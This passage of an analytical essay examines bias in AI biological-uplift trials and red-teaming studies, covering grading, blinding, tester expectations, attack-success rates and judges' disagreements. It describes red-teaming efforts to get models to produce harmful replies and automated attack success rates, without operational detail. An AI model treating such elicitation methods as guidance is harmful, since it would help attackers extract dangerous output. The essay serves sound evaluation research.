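The instruments recorded who succeeded but not why the others failed. A common interpretation of the trial was that AI can't pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained through hands-on work. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this interpretation against the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. They worked with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and published the results in November.

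Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the DNA task, which starts with choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to combine, a step that needs no manual skill. In the original data, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and recoded each person by what the notebook showed they had used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another 4 the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the bench rises from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%).

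The figures all come from the AI arm, so there was no assignment to hide from the coders. But knowing how each person's attempt turned out, or what the AI had advised, could have influenced them, and Rodriguez and colleagues' account of the recoding does not mention blinding to either. A coder who knows that someone failed, and who suspects the AI's advice, may read an unclear notebook entry as a wrong choice. SecureBio also had a view on the matter, having published an essay on the "myth" of the tacit knowledge barrier.

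The coders had limited room for bias, because the right answer was known and a notebook usually shows which pieces a person used. Even if they had wrongly counted five people as having chosen badly, the corrected bench success rate would be 12 in 34, or 35%, still well above 21%. A more important problem is that they coded only the last attempt. Someone might choose correctly, fail at the bench several times, and then try other pieces. That failure would be counted as a bad choice, although poor bench work came first.

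People who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work, so the others might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done, and say only that the rate could be "as high as 41%".

Their main point holds despite these doubts. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and the recoding shows that this could account for many more failures than the original data implied. It also illustrates the downside of trusting a real AI, which the sham experiments could not measure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect newer trials to find more uplift, but we can't measure how much from the transcripts, because that requires a control arm.

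### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for description

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson about how to study uplift. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Participants had two attempts at the three-day task of getting bacteria to make a harmless protein.

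On the first attempt, three of the five AI users and one of the five control participants finished. After the second attempt, four AI users and three control participants had finished. An instrument then confirmed the protein in samples from three AI users and two control participants. With groups this small, a one-person lead for the AI users is very weak evidence that AI helped, because the probability of a lead at least that large would be exactly one half if AI made no difference.

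The final measurement was objective, but the experts watching the participants could influence the result because they offered help to anyone who was stuck, for instance with writing another prompt. These experts must have known who had AI. Four control participants failed the first attempt, compared with two AI users, so the control arm probably received more help, which would hide uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the control arm's success rate at face value because of this help.

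They did not set out to prove uplift, and they argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense in this field because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record in detail what people do at each stage, which mistakes they make and how they respond to the AI's errors, and to give these observations the same weight as the numbers. They also doubt that anyone needs a single yes-or-no answer about uplift.

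Part of this argument is persuasive. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which suggests both why AI fails and where a safeguard might go. The Active Site trial also supports the argument, because its transcripts were more informative about the DNA task than its P values were. Trials of that size are also rare for practical reasons. Righetti puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the trial took four people more than a year.

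But the argument from human variety doesn't work, because randomization exists to deal with differences between people, and greater differences call for a larger sample, not for abandoning the comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues come close to accepting this when they discuss sample size. They suggest that the AI arm should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that an attacker would stop using AI after a failure. A very persistent attacker, with a p of 1%, would call for 100 people, to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one such case is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and without a comparison nobody would know whether the AI had caused it.

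Their advice on choosing a task has a similar problem. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any success with AI stands out. The core sequence in the Active Site trial was such a task, with a 6.6% success rate in the control arm. A task this hard works well if AI helps a lot, but if it helps only modestly, nearly everyone fails in both arms and the researchers learn very little.

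Description is also more open to expectancy effects than counting is. An observer who knows that a volunteer has AI, and expects it to help, has to decide which of many small events to write down. Expectations distorted even stopwatch timings in Doyen and colleagues' priming experiment, and a narrative leaves an observer far more freedom. Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly propose that several observers take notes independently and record what people do without guessing what they think or feel. They could go further by filming only the bench, with the screen out of view, and having the mistakes counted by someone who does not know which arm the volunteer is in.

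## Uplift trials scored on written plans and answers

Laboratory trials are expensive, so many uplift trials instead ask participants to write a plan or answer questions, and graders score the result. In these trials, the grading term (G) from the invented trial's sum can be large, whereas Active Site's instruments kept it close to zero. Its size depends on what the graders know and how much the scoring leaves to their judgement.

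### From a written answer to a score

Suppose a student in the invented trial writes "adjust the salt concentration as needed" in a plan for purifying a protein. The rubric, a list of the points a good plan should contain and the marks for each, gives two marks for a suitable salt concentration. A grader must decide whether the phrase earns both marks, one or none. If she thinks a capable student wrote it, it looks like sensible shorthand. If she thinks it came from a chatbot, she may dismiss it as filler or assume that the chatbot explained the details and the student left them out.

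Knowledge of the arm can also affect the steps before and after that decision. Someone who writes the rubric after reading a few answers may reward points that chatbots tend to include. An assistant preparing the answers may leave in a file name or a phrase such as "the model suggested" that reveals the arm. If graders receive one arm's answers a week after the other's, their standards may drift in between. When graders meet to settle disagreements, one who has guessed the arm can sway the others. A pass mark makes borderline decisions more important. If the pass mark is 8 and only one other person reached it, raising a 7 to an 8 doubles the number of passes but hardly changes the average.

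Researchers can easily close most of these routes by writing the rubric in advance and blinding the graders, but clues in the writing itself are harder to remove.

### RAND's panel of experts

Two trials from 2024 took opposite approaches to grading. Both tested models from 2023, so their results don't show what current models can do.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three researchers at RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to play attackers and write a plan. The main comparison involved 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

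Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. The final score, called viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (P = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for that difference of about −1.2 to +0.8, which includes a substantial benefit from AI.

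Mouton and colleagues describe the experts' qualifications and procedure in detail but don't state whether the experts knew which teams had used AI. Two of the eight worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, like the people whose plans they were judging. Some may have known which teams had AI even if the plans weren't labeled.

Such knowledge could easily have affected scores on this scale. A plan with "several modest flaws" scored 5 and one with "only minor flaws" scored 6, and reasonable people could easily disagree about which description fits. If one biologist and one security expert had each marked the AI teams' plans a point too low, those plans' viability scores would have fallen by about 0.25 points, which is more than the whole difference between the arms.

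The experts first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the person who had given the lowest score spoke first, followed by the person who had given the highest, and everyone then submitted a final score. This procedure can correct misreadings, but it also made the eight final scores no longer independent. On average, scores fell by more than 0.50 points between the first and final rounds, over twice the difference at issue in the trial.

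One extra team shows what this can do to a result. Its members were highly experienced with AI models, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 plans. But it finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they never held the discussion. Taking off half a point to allow for this leaves about 4.7, below the 5.11 of the best team in the main comparison. The team's first place may therefore have come from how its plan was graded. (Mouton and colleagues did not credit the AI for the score anyway, because the team had relied mainly on published research.)

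### OpenAI's blinded graders

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered sensitive questions without refusing. Everyone did the same five research tasks, in random order, within a five-hour session.

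Gryphon Scientific wrote a separate rubric for each task. One of its experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader then checked them. OpenAI states that the human graders did not see whether a participant had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for expert participants and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

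This procedure limits grading bias much better than RAND's, but it still has weaknesses. If the second expert could see the first one's scores, as "confirmed" suggests, their agreement is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than agreement between two people who scored separately. The accuracy rubric also worked in stages, so an answer that missed an early step earned nothing for the later steps in that category. One doubtful grading decision on an early step could therefore change a score by several points.

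OpenAI does not report asking the graders to guess who had used GPT-4, so we don't know how well the blinding worked. The graders had at least one clue, because the answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and include more relevant details.

Extra length can also raise a score even when graders don't recognise the AI's help. OpenAI found that completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, and suggested that people who search the web may not write down every detail they find. If so, the AI improved what people wrote down more than what they knew. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because fuller answers earn more marks whoever wrote them.

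### How far a small grading shift goes

Each arm of OpenAI's trial had 25 experts and 25 students, and each group of 25 produced 125 answers. Suppose the graders had recognised some of the AI-assisted answers and marked them one point too high, while marking the control answers correctly.

| AI-assisted answers marked one point too high | Added to the difference | Compared with the students' 0.25 | Compared with the experts' 0.88 |
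|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 40% | 11% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.25 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 200% | 57% |

Graders could have produced the students' entire result by scoring about 31 of the 125 answers one point too high. That much bias would explain only a modest part of the experts' result. To produce all of it, graders would have had to score 110 of the 125 answers one point too high, which is hard to believe of people following a detailed rubric.

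The experts' result is less secure as evidence that the effect differs from zero. OpenAI notes, apparently referring to the experts, that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. With 25 people in each arm and a one-sided test, significance requires a standard error below about 0.52 points. If the standard error was between 0.38 and 0.52, removing a bias of 0.25 points would make the result non-significant even as the only test.

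Nobody has shown that OpenAI's graders were biased, and the blinding makes a large bias unlikely. In clinical trials, the average unblinded assessor exaggerated outcomes on a scale by 0.23 standard deviations. If OpenAI's graders had known which arm each answer came from and been equally biased, the bias in the experts' scores would have been at most about 0.4 points.

A bias of this size would matter more near a threshold. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it treated as a level of increased concern. A grader who is unsure between 7 and 8 and picks 8 for AI users raises that count each time.

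### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic reports its uplift trials in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. In one series, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a comparison of AI companies' testing, lists groups of 8 to 10 people for one such trial and reports that the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading with a detailed rubric. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

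Hiring an outside firm keeps the developer's staff from marking the plans, which reduces one conflict of interest, but it does not blind anyone. Deloitte's graders could have had their own expectations about AI, and the Future of Life Institute's summary does not mention whether they knew who had used Claude.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a newer trial in which Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete virology laboratory protocol within 16 hours. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, each marking a mistake that would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of a control group of six people who had only the internet. Anthropic does not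 state who graded the protocols or whether the graders knew which group each protocol came from.

Gates leave less room for opinion than an overall mark does, but small errors across 18 of them add up. If graders changed one verdict in ten in favour of the newer model, they would remove up to 1.8 failures per protocol, most of the 2.3 that separated the two models. Grading errors are less likely to have changed Anthropic's main conclusion. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average fell below 1.8 failures, and to hide such a result, graders would have had to wrongly record more than 2.5 of the 4.3 failures.

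In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for hypothetical catastrophes, and several outside experts judged how workable each plan was and how much the model had contributed to it. This trial had no control arm, so there was no assignment to conceal. The other trials calculate uplift by comparing two groups, but here the experts had to estimate it by imagining what each participant would have written without AI. An expert who thinks highly of AI will probably imagine a worse plan, and so credit the model with more. The experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and thought the results similar to those of earlier models. They may well have been right, but their expectations could have influenced their judgement of uplift more directly than in any of the other trials.

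### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, relied much less on graders in their own study because many of their questions had a fixed correct answer. They tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could choose among several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

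The study had two cohorts with different designs. Ten people, mostly without scientific training, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, each alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did the long problem-solving and coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a task and a condition.

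Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often as people without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%.

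Several features of the trial protected its result from the researchers' expectations. The people who collected the data could not hint at the correct answers because they could not see them, except for two sets of questions that were already public. They also saw no results until data collection had finished, so they could not stop early when the results suited them. The platform logged every use of its AI models. Most participants doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat when they were supposed to work without AI.

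Biased grading is an unlikely explanation for the overall gain. On a troubleshooting test where participants had to select every correct statement and no others, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. A generous grader could most easily have created uplift on the long virology task, the only one for which Zhang and colleagues describe a marking rubric, but scores there were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. They think this task showed no uplift because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it.

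The study's weaknesses are in the assignment and in how participants may have reacted to it. Conditions alternated, and the ten people in the first cohort picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that listed their starting condition, so they could tell which condition came next. A rule that sent them to whichever test had the fewest completed tasks limited their choice but did not conceal the allocation. Those ten people also supplied most of the data, about 390 answers compared with about 60 from everyone else, based on the planned numbers of tasks. Their habits and attitudes therefore have a large influence on the results.

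Participants' attitudes may have differed between conditions. Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants to use AI when they had it, and after each task without AI asked them which of the day's biggest obstacles an AI might have helped them overcome. Answering that question dozens of times could have convinced them that working without AI was hopeless. Participants could also stop early if they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly check, so discouraged participants could easily have quit and scored lower.

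Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the estimate, and say they could not blind anyone because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". The short experiments with sham AI show that this claim is too broad, but it is probably right for tasks that last hours. Discouragement alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 17% on questions this hard, but it could have inflated the increase.

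### How style can unblind a grader

Zhang and colleagues also compared how people wrote. With AI, responses were about 38 words longer, and step-by-step lists were about 22 percentage points more common. Connecting words such as "therefore" were slightly more frequent, and the writing was slightly less clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many responses contained text as well as ideas from a model.

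A grader could use these habits to guess which arm an answer came from, which would be functional unblinding. Suppose the arms are the same size, and 15% of control answers and 37% of AI-assisted answers contain a step-by-step list. An answer with a list then has a 71% chance of coming from the AI arm (0.37 / 0.52). A grader who relied on lists alone would guess the arm correctly 61% of the time, not much better than chance. But length, vocabulary and tone are also clues, and a grader who reads dozens of answers to the same question may begin to notice recurring phrases.

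The figures on style come mostly from participants' free-text notes, and it is unclear whether any come from the scored answers. Many scored answers were selections from a list, so they had no writing style. The study shows that AI leaves traces in what people write, but it did not test whether a grader would notice them.

The closest test of what graders can recognise concerns expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, wrote research plans for protecting crops from disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. This is encouraging for blinding, but every team had AI, so the exercise did not test whether graders can distinguish AI-assisted work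 from unassisted work. AI may also have hidden the differences between specialists and generalists by making all the plans sound alike.

The human tests Anthropic reports in that card include no controlled uplift trial. Seven of the nine participants in the exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them, so their answers can't replace a control arm. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments.

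Researchers can reduce the clues by having everyone fill in the same form, with a word limit for each box, and by deleting any mention of AI before grading. A standard format probably helped keep the cardiologists blind in the ultrasound trial. Researchers could also ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from and publish a blinding index, which would show whether these steps had worked.

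### Answer keys, human graders and automated graders

An answer key removes nearly all grading bias because a computer can compare an answer with the key without interpreting anything. But someone must be able to write down the right answer in advance, which rules out most realistic planning tasks. Keys can also be too strict. Someone who selects four of the five correct statements scores the same as someone who selects none, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. AI users did better by that measure too.

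Questions with an answer key also become less useful over time. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found published questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI systems have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests in this area. Once a model can answer nearly every question, an uplift trial that uses those questions mainly measures whether people copy the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not always copy them, and the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

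Human experts can recognise what an answer key would miss, such as an unusual approach that would work or a fatal mistake in a fluent plan. But they are expensive and inconsistent, and they can have opinions about AI. A detailed rubric helps because it replaces one large judgement with many small ones, though as the critical-failure gates showed, these can still add up to a large bias if they all err in the same direction.

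An automated grader, usually a language model given the rubric, is cheap, can mark the same answer a hundred times, and has no professional stake in the result. Its scores can still depend on style. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more strongly than people did, and AI access tends to make answers longer. A model might also favour text it helped to write, which is a particular concern if a developer uses its own model as both assistant and grader.

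Automated scoring can also misjudge whether an approach would work. Anthropic warns that the scoring for one of its automated biology tests may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. In an uplift trial, such errors would cancel out only if both arms made the same kinds of choices. If AI steers people towards the standard approach that the scoring recognises, they will score higher than people who found a less common one that works just as well.

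Removing the condition label isn't enough to blind an automated grader. Zhang and colleagues used "condition-blind" language models to classify participants' notes, but many of the notes mention using an AI or having to manage without one, so a person or a model could work out the condition from them.

OpenAI's combination of human graders and an automated check is sensible if the two make different errors. If both give too much credit for length, their agreement reflects a shared bias and doesn't confirm the scores. Researchers could test for this by rewriting a sample of control answers in a chatbot's style, without adding content, and having both kinds of grader mark both versions. Any difference in the marks would come from style alone, and researchers could compare it with the measured uplift.

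## Red teaming, where the tester knows what is being looked for

In an uplift trial, researchers choose the task and somebody other than the participant usually marks the result. Red teamers have far more control. They decide what to try and how long to persist, and they often decide whether an attempt succeeded, so one person's expectations can affect both the effort and the grading. (RAND's 2024 study of biological attack plans was an uplift trial, although RAND called it a red-team study.)

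Red teamers also have to know roughly what the organisers want to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes "targeted red-teaming" for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities. In late 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for harmful stereotypes in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency. They produced over 1,000 successful prompts. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), this year's testers looked for data leaks instead. Testers looking for stereotypes will find few data leaks, even if there are many.

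### From the briefing to the report

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early Anthropic exercise in unusual detail. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from chatbots that varied in size and safety measures. Testers still make the same kinds of decisions today, although those chatbots are long obsolete.

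The briefing told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics. That wording is a demand characteristic because it implies that the AI can behave badly and that a good tester will prove it. Testers then chose a topic and wrote a short plan. A tester who thought the chatbot was unsafe might plan carefully, while one who thought it was safe might pick a topic just to get through the task.

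Testers could make each conversation as long as they liked, but most lasted between one and four turns. Workers on the main platform earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five completed conversations, so a tester who expected to fail had a financial reason to stop early. Some testers produced near-identical attempts in bulk, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to this incentive.

Finally, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, without a definition of "harmful". A tester who expected bad behaviour might give a rude but harmless reply a 3, while a more trusting tester might give it a 2. Ganguli and colleagues counted 3 and above as a success when they reduced the ratings to yes or no, so that one-point difference would change the result. On average, testers reported success about 35% of the time.

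Ganguli and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random and did not tell testers which one they had, so a chatbot's reputation could not bias the comparison. But testers could still form beliefs about a chatbot while talking to it. One type of chatbot tended to stay harmless by being evasive. After a few evasive replies, a tester might decide that no attack would work and stop trying, which would make the chatbot look even safer.

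Testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, but an automated harmlessness score indicated that larger chatbots trained on human feedback were harder to provoke into harmful replies. That score isn't independent evidence, because it came from a model trained on testers' own choices of the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic had trained those chatbots to score well on it.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

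Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish red teaming that provides an "existence proof" from red teaming that measures something. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, and other people can get the same result with the same input and settings, the model has that failure, however much the tester wanted to find it. A failure that appears once in fifty repeats is still a failure, although other people may need many repeats to see it.

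Readers can accept an existence proof without knowing how hard the tester tried, but someone competent still has to check the output. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate bomb-making instructions, and a tester who expects danger may accept useless instructions as real.

Readers need to know how hard a tester tried in order to interpret a failure rate. Suppose two testers each cover 100 topics on the same model, and every conversation has an independent 5% chance of producing a failure. One tester thinks the model is safe and gives up on a topic after 5 conversations. The other thinks it is unsafe and tries up to 20, stopping at the first failure. The first will find failures on about 23 topics (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23) and the second on about 64 (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Both would report about 5% if they counted failures per conversation instead, because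 the second tester's extra failures come with extra conversations. That measure corrects for differences in persistence but not in skill or care.

Unequal effort is hard to correct for afterwards. VentureBeat reports that automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate with a hundred attempts would be over 99%. Some targets must be much harder than others, so a few attempts are not enough to reliably calculate what a persistent tester would have found.

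Judgement changes the rate too. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true failure rate, h is the proportion of real failures the judge catches, and f is the proportion of acceptable replies the judge wrongly counts as failures. In their example, two models both fail half the time, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A judge suspicious of the second model could produce this result by catching 76% of the first model's failures and 90% of the second's, while wrongly counting as failures 16% of the first model's acceptable replies and 30% of the second's. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so a check of overall accuracy would miss the bias.

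CyberScoop quotes a Microsoft executive who said that GPT-5 ranked among OpenAI's safest models when Microsoft's red team tested it. A low failure count supports that comparison only if the team tried as hard and judged as strictly when it tested the earlier models. OpenAI's own campaigns for GPT-5 involved more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers, but that total doesn't show whether earlier models received as much testing.

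A finding that a model never failed is the easiest result for a tester to produce by not trying. If 300 independent attempts to make a model fail are all unsuccessful, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 1% (the usual approximation for the 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts). This limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the chatbots' ability to write code, although the chatbots had learned partly from code, so their data can't show that the chatbots were safe against such misuse.

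### Evidence about testers

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that changes what human red teamers expect of a model and measures the effect. The case for expectancy effects in red teaming is an inference from experiments on other tasks and from evidence that testers differ a lot in effort and judgement.

In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the overall success rate of 35% mostly reflects those people's habits and beliefs. There is more reason to trust the main comparisons between chatbots, which held up when the researchers allowed for very prolific testers and for unusually good or bad ones.

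Employers also influence testers' effort. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They conclude that organisational resistance and inertia, among other things, make the testing less effective. Interviews can't establish how many failures the testers missed as a result, but a team whose managers expect a clean result before a launch may well get less time to look for failures.

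People also disagree about what counts as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. Agreement between the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 with yes-or-no ratings, and to 0.55 when they left out the tester's rating. Testers may therefore judge their own attempts slightly differently from how others do.

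Ambiguous attempts can change a success rate considerably. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are ambiguous. The success rate is 60% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

Written definitions would help, but many researchers don't provide them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two models. The judges were unanimous on 928 replies and rated nearly all of those harmless. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

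| Judge | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two automated judges in the table disagree about which model is safer, while the human labels show little difference between the models. The paper's first author assigned all of those labels, so they are only a reference point. The judges are software, so their disagreement can't come from hoping for a particular result, and some of the disagreements were plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. A human tester without a written definition also has plenty of room for judgement, and an expectation can push every doubtful case in the same direction.

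Testers' backgrounds also matter. *STAR* (2024) cites evidence that race, gender and region influence judgements of offensive content. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which testers from the group targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This may reflect expertise, as Kim and colleagues believe, or people who have met a prejudice many times may be quicker to see it in an ambiguous reply. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. Kim and colleagues' own study, in which 20 people in South Korea tested chatbots for prejudice against graduates of regional universities, can't distinguish them either. All 20 belonged to the targeted group, and the researchers selected them partly on their descriptions of bad experiences with the stereotype.

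*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on expectations, but its testers were AI systems. The researchers took five briefings from real exercises with human testers, rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail, and gave these to the same AI attacker. The attacker succeeded 18.3% of the time when the briefing named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when it named a narrower one and 17.3% when it also named a specific harm. It succeeded more often with briefings that included examples than with those that didn't (21.7% against 14.4%), but only some of the five original briefings had examples, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

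These results show that a briefing can change a failure rate even when the tester's ability stays the same. They don't show whether people would react similarly. Unlike a person, an AI attacker running a fixed procedure can't get discouraged and stop early. Feffer and colleagues want their work to motivate studies with human participants. They also argue, correctly, that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions the tester was given, though a reproducible failure is informative whatever the briefing was.

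Researchers could test the effect of human expectations with a fairly simple experiment. They could give every tester the same model, tell a random half that it had done badly in earlier tests and the other half that it had done well, and record how long each tester spent and how many attempts they made. The testers would rate their own conversations, and so would judges who did not know what each tester had been told. A difference between the two groups in the judges' ratings would show that the expectation changed what testers did. A larger difference in the testers' own ratings would suggest that it also changed how they judged the replies.

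### Remedies

Hiding the model's identity is often easy. Gray Swan, an AI security company, kept 22 models anonymous in a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (Gray Swan, 2025). Organisers should also assign models at random, since testers who can choose may favour the ones that seem weak. Organisers should then check whether the blinding worked. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of AI systems that evaluate research ideas, asked its expert raters to guess which system they were rating and found no significant correlation between their guesses and the correct answers. Red teamers may find guessing easier because they spend longer probing a model's habits. A developer's staff will know that they are testing their company's new model, but they needn't know whether they have the version from before or after a safety fix.

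Fixed time limits prevent the most obvious differences in effort. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, so results from different exercises are rarely comparable. Within an exercise, every model should get the same time from similar testers. This doesn't guarantee equal effort, because a tester can give up before the time ends. Logs of the number and length of attempts would help reveal that.

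A stopping rule deals with persistence more directly. Organisers might require ten conversations on each topic, even after a tester finds a failure, and report the proportion of topics with a failure after one, five and ten conversations. But testers waste time on topics where they have run out of ideas, and their last few attempts may be half-hearted.

With separate judges, the tester doesn't decide what counts as a failure. The US standards agency NIST used them in ARIA, a pilot programme that tested seven AI applications. NIST's briefing told red teamers to make an application cross set "redlines", and its evaluation plan had trained assessors judge the conversations. Testers also filled in questionnaires, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Collecting both is sensible, since a tester may be able to explain something that isn't clear from the transcript. But assessors can have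 their own opinions of a company, so organisers should remove the model's name and the tester's rating before assessors read a transcript. Assessors also need a written definition of failure, or their expectations will simply replace the tester's. Like blinded graders in an uplift trial, they can't correct for differences in how hard testers try.

### Why testers need information

Many red teamers would reply that these controls suit measurement rather than search. Open-ended red teaming aims to find problems that nobody has listed, and people search better when they know how a system works, what it is for and where similar systems have failed, so a suspicious tester may be the best kind. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions loose to encourage creativity, and thought afterwards that mentioning code might have prompted code-related attempts, which nobody made. Kim and colleagues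 want testers with personal experience of a prejudice because outsiders may overlook its subtler forms.

This is a good argument for informing testers and letting them follow hunches when the aim is to find failures. It doesn't justify calculating a rate from the results. Organisers can also give testers useful information without passing on opinions. Testers may need to know what tools a model can use, but they don't need to hear that the last team found it very safe.

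An organisation that wants to find failures and also compare models can let informed testers search freely first, then turn what they find into a fixed set of tests, run it on every model, and have blind judges score the results. If the testers searched only one model, that model will tend to look worse than the others, because the tests were chosen for having worked on it. Searching all the models equally hard would reduce this bias, as would building the set from failures of a model outside the comparison.

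## Human ratings of how safe a model's answers are

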